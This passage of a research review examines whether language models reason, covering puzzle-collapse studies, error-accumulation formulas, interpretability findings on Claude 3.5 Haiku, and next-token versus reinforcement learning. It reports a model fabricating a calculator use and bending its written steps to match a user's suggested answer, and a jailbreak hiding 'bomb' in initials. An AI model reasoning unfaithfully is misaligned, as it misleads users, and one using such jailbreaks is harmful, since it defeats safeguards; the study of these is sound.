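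Other critics blamed the collapse on random sampling, which occasionally produces a bad token. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always took the most probable token, and it collapsed at eight disks. With sampling, it had solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Random sampling was therefore not the main cause. Other small errors could still be the main cause, because the most probable token can be wrong.

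### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy precisely. Writing out the moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that using tools is different from understanding, and cited Searle's Chinese room. They compared the models to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software can do it. The comparison is only partly fair, because the student's software does the work being tested, whereas these models wrote the program themselves, and a correct program solves the puzzle for any number of disks. They also raised a better objection, that programs for this puzzle are probably common in the training data,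 so a model may have remembered one. In either case, if a model can write out the whole method but makes an illegal move at move 40, its failure is in carrying out the method rather than finding it.

Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* welcomed Apple's result but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. It argued that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations, and that an AI program had solved this puzzle in 1957. Error-free execution is a reasonable standard for a tool but an odd test of reasoning, since we don't usually conclude from a mistake at move 40 that a person can't reason.

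### How small errors multiply

An older argument predicts failures like these for any system that writes one token at a time. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is its best-known advocate. If each token has some chance of being wrong, and nothing can repair a wrong one, then the chance that the text is still correct shrinks exponentially with its length. With p for the chance that a step is right and n for the number of steps,

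P(no errors) = pⁿ

For the Tower of Hanoi, we can treat each move as a step:

| Disks | Moves | Flawless run at 99% accuracy per move | Flawless run at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If a model makes each move with 99 percent accuracy, going from five disks to eight cuts its success rate from 73 to 8 percent. Scores can therefore collapse suddenly without a collapse in reasoning. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticizes the Apple study for neglecting simple explanations in favor of a more exciting one.

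A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. If the first error with eight disks usually comes at around move 50, the model makes about one error in 50 moves. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time (0.98³¹ ≈ 0.53), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Errors must become more frequent in larger puzzles or later in an answer.

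In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) also found that a constant error rate fits the data poorly. They asked two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorized list of moves would be useless, and supplied an exact rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased. They propose that the attention step gives slightly wrong weights to earlier tokens, and that these errors add up over a long text until the total crosses a threshold and the model picks a wrong token.

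Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, which measures the noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

If r is 0.0001, an invented value, the predicted accuracy is 99.997 percent for 31 moves, 46 percent for 127 and 14 percent for 255. A constant error rate per move that gave 46 percent accuracy for 127 moves would give only 83 percent for 31. Raju and Netrapalli's curve therefore stays near 100 percent for short tasks and then drops steeply, much as Apple's scores did. This kind of error would also occur without random sampling.

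The formula fitted well in most cases across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The errors in attention were inferred from the scores, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, so the good fit supports the explanation without proving it.

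### When a model can correct itself

The simple formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. In a chain of thought, a model can write a wrong step and then correct it. In Apple's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote out several wrong solutions to medium-sized puzzles before a correct one. Those written steps may not reflect everything the model computed, but the final answers were right, which would be very unlikely if an early error always ruined what followed.

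Suppose a model makes an error in a fraction e of its steps and fixes a fraction d of those errors. Then

P(no errors left) = (1 − e × (1 − d))ⁿ

If a model makes each move with 99.9 percent accuracy and nine in ten errors are corrected, its chance of solving the puzzle is 97 percent with eight disks, 90 percent with ten, and practically zero with twenty. Correcting a constant share of errors therefore only increases the number of moves a model can make before it is likely to fail, and longer tasks need better correction.

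A model can also make mistakes when checking its own work. In a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly rejected several good moves for breaking a rule, then accepted a plan whose third move broke that same rule. On the largest puzzles, it often settled on an early wrong answer. Training on correct text written by people may also make it harder for a model to recover from its own errors, which is a separate objection to next-token prediction.

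The argument also applies less well to ordinary writing than to puzzles, because a sentence has many acceptable continuations and a clumsy word rarely ruins an essay. Apple's simulator accepted solutions that were longer than necessary, so a model could undo a pointless move, but a single illegal move ended the attempt.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, and worked like this:

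1. A program gives the model the current position, the previous move and the rule that needs no recursion. It asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. The program discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It passes the winning position to a fresh copy of the model, which sees none of the earlier work.

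If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance that the right one gets k votes ahead first is

P(right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If the model answers each step correctly 99.9 percent of the time and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is then about 99.9 percent, and the actual run had no errors. Without voting, the chance would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

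Voting only works if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, one step needed 18 votes before the right answer won. In the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the first disk listed on a peg, which was the bottom one, for the top one.

In Checker Jumping, models do repeat their mistakes. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the correct strategy and had them make each move in isolation. Most steps were almost always right, but with 12 or more checkers of each color, OpenAI's o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. If a model has a 40 percent chance of getting a step right, voting with a margin of three lowers that chance to 23 percent. Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the model also write several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, so it could notice when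 a move led to trouble. o4-mini could then solve puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, while the version that took every step in isolation failed beyond 11. Different models also had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty didn't come only from the puzzle.

### The model and the system around it

The million-step result is stronger evidence about the system than about the model. People chose the rule and the size of each step, and an ordinary program kept track of the position and counted the votes. The model only had to apply a short rule to one position at a time, which a few lines of code could do perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with ideas and plans) from execution (carrying them out), and they tested only execution.

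They did find that models usually suggest the same rule when nobody supplies one. In a smaller experiment, gpt-4.1-mini itself split multiplication problems into simpler parts and voted on both the splits and the answers. Its accuracy reached 100 percent for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95 percent for six-digit pairs.

The result refutes the claim that writing one token at a time makes long, exact tasks impossible. The model generated all its answers that way, and the system corrected the errors before they could affect later steps. Computers and communication networks also need error correction, because bits sometimes flip. The question of whether the ability belongs to the model or to the whole system resembles the dispute about the man in the Chinese room, but the answer makes little difference to whether the task gets done.

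### Newer models on the original puzzles

Later tests without such a system found similar limits at first. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) again found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 broke down at seven or eight disks. Most of the open models in *BeyondBench* (2025) could manage three to five disks and failed completely at six or more.

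*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each at several levels of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, all six passed the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level, although it solved the most puzzles overall, about 80 percent, and got furthest in Checker Jumping. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did well, while the other four models often failed from the second level on. All six models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results don't show where the limit is now.

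Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, and that a sudden collapse suggests pattern matching. But the formula they give, pⁿ, implies that a model following the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate would also collapse suddenly.

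## Rhymes, sums and written steps inside a language model

Puzzle scores alone can't show whether a model follows an algorithm. Researchers at Anthropic, who have access to the internals of the company's commercial models, looked for more direct evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They traced how it produced particular words, then altered its internal activity to check whether the tracing was correct.

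### Finding features and changing them

One neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the model's activity that stand for something, such as a place, a rhyme or a type of request. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found features by training a second network to imitate part of the first. The imitation had to reproduce what the small network in each transformer block adds to a token's vector, as a sum of fixed directions:

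addition = a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + … + error

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is how active that feature is. Training penalized the imitation for errors and for using many features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. A person can then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

The label is only a guess, and researchers test it by steering: they set a feature's activity to a new value and see what the model writes. In 2024, a team at Anthropic found a feature in another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that when the team fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am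 the Golden Gate Bridge." This showed that the feature affects the model's output and doesn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge.

Ameisen and colleagues also calculated how much each active feature contributes to later ones, and used the results to diagram the steps behind a single word. The diagram describes the model that imitates Claude, so they had to test the main steps by steering Claude itself.

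### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to a rhyming couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, finding a rhyme only at the end of the line.

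When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 percent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, these interventions changed the last word only if the researchers made them at the line break. The "rabbit" feature also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, so it affected the wording before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

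This is strong evidence that a model can choose words in advance even though it writes one token at a time. Such planning is also compatible with training on prediction, because a model that already has candidates for the rhyme can better predict the words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planning in the others, or the model may not always plan.

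In at least one case the model seems not to have planned ahead. A prompt meant to bypass its safety training hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words and asked the model to combine those initials. Separate features made each letter more likely, and the researchers found nothing that represented the whole word until the model had written it.

### Combining two facts

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorized a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

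To test the middle step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorized sentence about Dallas would not explain this. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features instead, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states.

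The diagram also contained a connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model seems to have used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. When the researchers swapped in places that are not American states, they had to inject them more strongly to change the answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two main routes in parallel. One estimated the sum as roughly 92. The other used the last digits. A feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and indicates that the sum ends in 5. The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Combining the two routes gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

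When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, but it would have given 92 in the second case. The routes for the last digit and the rough size were largely separate, since suppressing the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features didn't change the last digit.

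The 6-and-9 feature was also active in texts with no plus sign. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped to predict the final 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A memorized list of sums would probably not have helped the model predict the year of a citation.

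Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the diagram showed that the model had used a different one. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned separately how to do them. The model really did add the numbers, even though its explanation was wrong.

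### How much the method leaves unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Their imitation of the small networks inside Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the small networks in a smaller, 18-layer model with an imitation and compared the most probable next tokens before and after. On prompts that the original model got right without being very confident, the two versions agreed only half the time.

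The diagrams also leave out much of the attention step. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. In the hidden-word example, Lindsey and colleagues concluded that an important part of the later refusal depended on this missing step.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) identifies another problem with this type of imitation. The researchers built a tiny network that checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. It makes the two comparisons first and combines them in a second layer. The imitation reproduced the network's output perfectly, but computed it directly from the inputs without using any second-layer features. Its training rewards accuracy and few active features, and computing the answer directly can score well on both.

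This problem probably doesn't undermine the Texas step, because swapping the state changed the real model's output. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because it may be a shortcut that exists only in the imitation. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode report on the website Neuronpedia that they have replicated and extended the tracing work. Replication makes it less likely that the original results were accidents, but it can't remove a bias in the method.

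### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three kinds of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect.

The first is conceptual understanding, which connects the different ways one thing can appear. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which links descriptions of the bridge in different languages with photographs of it. They also mention a feature for eyes that responds to words for eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws an eye.

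The second kind, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts. The Othello model has it because it updates its internal board as the game goes on. Other facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, stay fixed after training. Ameisen and colleagues studied how their 18-layer model completes a sentence about Jordan's sport. Features for Jordan led to "basketball", while features for the word "sport" raised the probability of sports in general. Suppressing either group of features greatly reduced the probability of "basketball" but had less effect on the other group.

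The third is principled understanding, in which a single rule replaces many separate facts. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers and return to zero at 113, as a clock returns to zero at 12, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 training passes, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

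Nanda's team found that the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ cos(2π × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five speeds of rotation, k. The right answer gets the maximum of 1 at every speed. One speed isn't enough. At k = 1, the wrong answer 12 gets 0.998, which is almost as good. At k = 28, it gets only 0.014, but now 17 gets 0.998. With several speeds added together, only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

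The sums are the clearest of the three examples, because researchers could work out the rule and see the network move from memorizing answers to using the rule. The rule appeared only when training also pushed the network's parameters toward zero, which favors simple solutions. The experiment shows that training on prediction can produce a general rule, but not how often it does so in a language model, because this network did only one kind of sum.

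Beckmann and Queloz accept that models also use memorized passages, word statistics and shallow shortcuts, often alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. The two routes from Dallas to Austin would be an example. They think it is more useful to ask which mechanism a model uses for a particular task than whether language models understand in general, because a general verdict would hide these differences.

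### Heuristics and borrowed names

Steering experiments can show that a mechanism causes a model's answer, but this alone doesn't show reasoning, since a bad rule of thumb also causes answers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the addition as several heuristics working together instead of one coherent procedure. Still, combining a good estimate with an exact last digit is a valid way to add, and schoolchildren also memorize the sums of single digits. Whether the method is a heuristic matters less than how far it extends. The study examined sums of two-digit numbers, and a model would start to make mistakes on longer numbers if its estimate became too rough.

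Features may also match human concepts only loosely. People choose the labels, and a feature they label "Texas" may respond to other things as well. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example usually responds to the state's law and government. Steering can also require unnatural settings. To make the model give a synonym when the prompt asked for an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity.

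Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cites a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the programs understood. He suggested using a meaningless name such as "G0034" and seeing whether the claim still seemed convincing. The rhyme result does fairly well on this test. Even if the feature is called G0034, it still becomes active before the line begins, suppressing it still changes the whole line, and the new line still leads sensibly to a different rhyme. Whether to call this planning is then partly a choice of words. The bridge feature is less like a human concept, because a person who thought very hard about the Golden Gate Bridge would not conclude that they were the bridge.

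### Written steps that misdescribe the computation

Claude gave its account of the sum after giving the answer, so the account could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so its written steps may influence the answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps sometimes described its internal computation accurately and sometimes didn't. In one problem, it needed the square root of 0.64, and its internal features showed it working out the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the diagram of its internal features suggested that it had guessed.

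In a third version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backward, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value, in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader might have taken 0.8 for a reasonable estimate. But when the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps changed to match it. When the problem used a square root instead, the model calculated the root correctly and reached the right answer despite the user's suggestion.

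Other experiments tested whether written steps need to be correct to be useful. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search program before the solution. Even models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. The researchers also trained models on problems paired with unrelated steps. These models did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and in some cases better.

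This shows that intermediate text can help a model even when the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because these models learned a narrow task in an artificial notation, while a chatbot learns how words are ordinarily used before it learns to write chains of thought. The same caveat applies to a 2024 experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, in which rows of dots worked in place of readable steps.

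Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the maze experiment, compares a chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this hypothesis, the words make the model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training, and their literal meaning matters little. The hypothesis explains why irrelevant steps can help, but it doesn't explain as well why changing the content of a step changes the answer in some tasks.

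### Written steps as stored results

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose that the tokens store the state of an unfinished computation. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would need these words because nothing else survives from one interval to the next. But they would leave out most of your thinking, and you might use abbreviations that no one else could interpret.

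Their second example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. Each number depends on all the earlier ones. After 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, the next is

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers to get 42, but someone who saw only the list would not learn the formula. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and an observer would misread every step, though the program would still work.

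The examples show that text can be necessary to a computation without explaining it, but not that language models use a private code. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on ordinary language may lead models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, since an elaborate code would go against most of what the models have learned. Their general claim that the steps are not a faithful explanation is too strong, because the steps in the square-root example did match the computation. The better conclusion is that one can't tell from the text alone whether the steps are faithful.

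### When changing the steps changes the answer

If the tokens store results, changing them should sometimes change the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. The model's answer depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and little in others.

Quanta Magazine reports similar variation within single chains of thought. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30 and 60 percent of the steps in leading open reasoning models had little effect on the answers to mathematical questions. Removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. The remaining steps had more influence, so the result doesn't suggest that the whole chain is irrelevant to the answer. A step may also have little effect because the information in it appears elsewhere. If a model writes an intermediate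 result twice, removing one copy may not change the answer, even though removing both would make it wrong.

The hidden word "bomb" shows how written text can supply something that was missing inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word, began to answer, and refused to continue only at the start of the next sentence. By then, features for making a bomb had become active on the model's own phrase about making one. When Lindsey and colleagues activated one of those features as soon as the model had written the word, it could refuse immediately. In this case, the ordinary meaning of the model's own words affected what it did next.

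Longer training won't necessarily make chains of thought more accurate. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted it would encourage faithful steps. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, by contrast, says that current models reason as a person would and that anyone can read the chain of thought behind the company's 2026 geometry proof. But OpenAI published only a summary, which two people had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models private, so outsiders can't check whether changing a step in one would change the answer.

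## Path-finding, reinforcement learning and the limits of training on prediction

Reinforcement learning contributes to the success of today's reasoning models, so researchers have tried to isolate the effect of prediction. Some have trained models solely to predict the solutions to a simple puzzle. Others have compared base models with copies further trained with reinforcement learning.

### A path with one hard step

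The puzzle comes from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. Several arms lead out from a start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, then the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. The following example, with three arms, is adapted from Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024):

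2→7, 5→10, 4→9, 1→3, 8→2, 4→5, 10→6, 9→1, 4→8

The start is 4 and the goal is 7, so the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The puzzle is easy to solve backward, because the only connection into 7 comes from 2, and the only one into 2 comes from 8, which is connected to the start. Solving it forward requires choosing among three nodes at the first step, and every later step follows the only connection available.

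During training, the model sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. When it learns to predict the 2, it has already seen the 8, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", because the model relies on cues from its teacher, as the horse Clever Hans did. The cheat works for every node except the first one after the start.

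Suppose there are five arms, each with four nodes after the start. A model that has learned only the cheat has to guess the first node:

average loss per node = (ln 5 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.40

P(whole path right) = 1/5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 20%

The model predicts three of the four nodes perfectly when given the correct earlier ones, but when it generates the path itself, it picks the wrong arm four times out of five.

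The experiments matched this closely. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pre-trained GPT-2 and a non-transformer network called Mamba on up to 200,000 puzzles. The models fitted the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same kind their accuracy was about one divided by the number of arms. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

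Training fails to find the backward method because the network gets no partial credit on the first node. It would have to combine several lookups, and one wrong lookup would ruin the answer. If it had to choose each of four lookups from ten possible operations, only one of the 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations would lower the loss. Factoring a product of primes has the same difficulty. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that once a model has perfected the cheat, finding the path is at least as hard to learn as parity. Parity means telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, and someone who knows all but one of the bits can still only guess.

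### Changing the order or the target

One remedy was to train the models to write the path backward, from the goal to the start. Every step is then a simple lookup, and even models without pre-training learned the task. The networks were therefore strong enough to follow the connections, and the original failure had another cause.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the earlier part of the answer during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. This removed the cheat, but it made the task so hard that most models couldn't fit even the training puzzles. By Frydenlund's count, the method worked in 5 of 15 experiments. In one successful case, the model learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as you would expect if it was working backward from the goal.

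Frydenlund reproduced the failure but found that it depends partly on how the puzzle is written. When each arm's connections were kept together and the start and goal came before the list, ordinary next-token training succeeded in all 11 trials, with two to five arms. When the connections were shuffled, it failed in every trial, even if the start and goal came first. So next-token training can produce a model that looks ahead, at least when the input is easy to follow, which weakens any general claim that prediction can't teach planning. However, a person could still solve the puzzle from a shuffled list.

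### Predicting several tokens at once

Another remedy is multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several upcoming tokens at each position. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on puzzles with two arms. Models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50 percent accuracy, while those trained to predict the next two tokens reached 100 percent with 500,000 training examples. Both kinds of model wrote their answers one token at a time, so writing that way did not cause the failure.

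Huang and colleagues worked out why the extra target helps in a simplified case, using a two-layer network and a path with one node between the start and the goal. The extra target is the goal itself, and predicting it trains the first layer directly to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node that leads there. With next-token training, the two layers have to learn their parts together, and neither is useful without the other.

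Multi-token training can also help when the cheat is impossible. Huang and colleagues tested it on a tree that branches at every step, so the previous node never reveals the next one. Next-token training improved with more data on this task, but multi-token training usually did better. In another test, models had to set variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Accuracy was 10.4 percent with next-token training and 87.5 percent when the model learned to predict seven tokens ahead. On an arithmetic game called Countdown, however, accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent.

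More arms make the puzzle harder for multi-token prediction too. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed with five arms of length five, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens was always right. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) reports that another variant solved several versions of the puzzle with a pre-trained GPT-2. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), however, adding multi-token targets made models clearly worse at predicting the next token. Some leading models, such as DeepSeek-V3, have still used multi-token prediction in training.

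It is unclear how often ordinary text poses the same problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that novels do, because an author may plan a backstory to resolve a conflict that appears earlier in the book. A model could learn to predict the resolution from the preceding text without learning to plan for it, and then write contrived plots. They did not test this. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chose a rhyme before it began a line of verse, so language models do develop some ability to plan. Models may learn to plan rhymes more easily because a rhyme affects several of the words before it, so even a rough idea of the rhyme helps to predict them. Partial progress towards finding the first node of the path does not improve prediction in this way.

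### A different problem from accumulating errors

The model fails the path puzzle because it has never learned to make the crucial prediction. The answer is only a few tokens long, so this failure is separate from the build-up of small errors in a long text, which affects even a model that is nearly always right about the next token.

The two problems need different solutions. A program that detects errors and backtracks can correct the mistakes of a model that has learned the method but sometimes gets a step wrong. With the path puzzle, such a program could reject wrong arms until the model guessed the right one, which would take five attempts on average with five arms. But then the program would be doing the part of the task that requires looking ahead.

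### What a next-token model can compute

Defenders of next-token prediction can point to two mathematical results. The first follows from the product rule: for any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. This includes the distribution of perfect solutions to the path puzzle, where the ideal predictor gives the right first node a probability of 1. But the rule guarantees only that this predictor exists, not that a transformer of a given size can compute its probabilities or that training will find it.

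The second result is that transformers can compute more when they write a chain of thought than when they answer at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite proofs of this by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Feng and colleagues. The intermediate tokens allow more computation in sequence. In a transformer with 8 layers, a computation can pass through only 8 layers before the model has to produce a token. If the model first writes 100 intermediate tokens, each one is fed back in as input, and the computation can pass through about 800 layers.

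Like the product rule, these proofs are about what some choice of parameters could do, not what a model would learn. Theoretical work on learning, by Malach and by Wies and colleagues, shows that some multi-step tasks are practically impossible to learn from the answers alone but become learnable by next-token prediction if the training text spells out each step.

A model could solve the path puzzle more easily by writing "7, 2, 8, 4" as working and then giving the path in the right order. It would need training text that includes such working, but people often publish an answer without the false starts and rough work that led to it. Reinforcement learning might fill this gap, because it can reward any working that leads to a correct answer, even if nobody has written it down.

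### Copying masters and learning from play

McGoldrick uses two chess systems to illustrate the difference between the two kinds of training. The first learned from a database of grandmaster games and plays the move a grandmaster would most likely make. The second is an imaginary engine that has explored every possible game and plays the move with the best chance of winning. McGoldrick argues that it would be strange to call the second system a next-move predictor, and that reinforcement learning moves language models toward it.

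The comparison is right about the goal of reinforcement learning but makes the exploration look too easy. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch by playing against itself. A language model has vastly more possible moves, since it can write any token at every step, and random text would almost never solve a problem. Training therefore has to start from a base model, whose output probabilities determine what gets tried. A closer analogy would be a chess system that first copies grandmasters and then practices mostly with moves that a grandmaster might play.

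The usual training method also needs some successes to learn from. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and become more likely, while wrong ones get −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

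### Giving the base model many attempts

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will probably fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

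Researchers compared models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and usually overtook them. Training raised one model's score on new mathematics problems from 10.2 to 28.3 percent with one attempt, but lowered it from 69.1 to 63.9 percent with 256 attempts. On a set of 30 competition problems, one original model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

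Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. If training raises A to 90 percent and lowers B to zero, the average success rate rises from 16 to 45 percent, but the model can no longer solve B.

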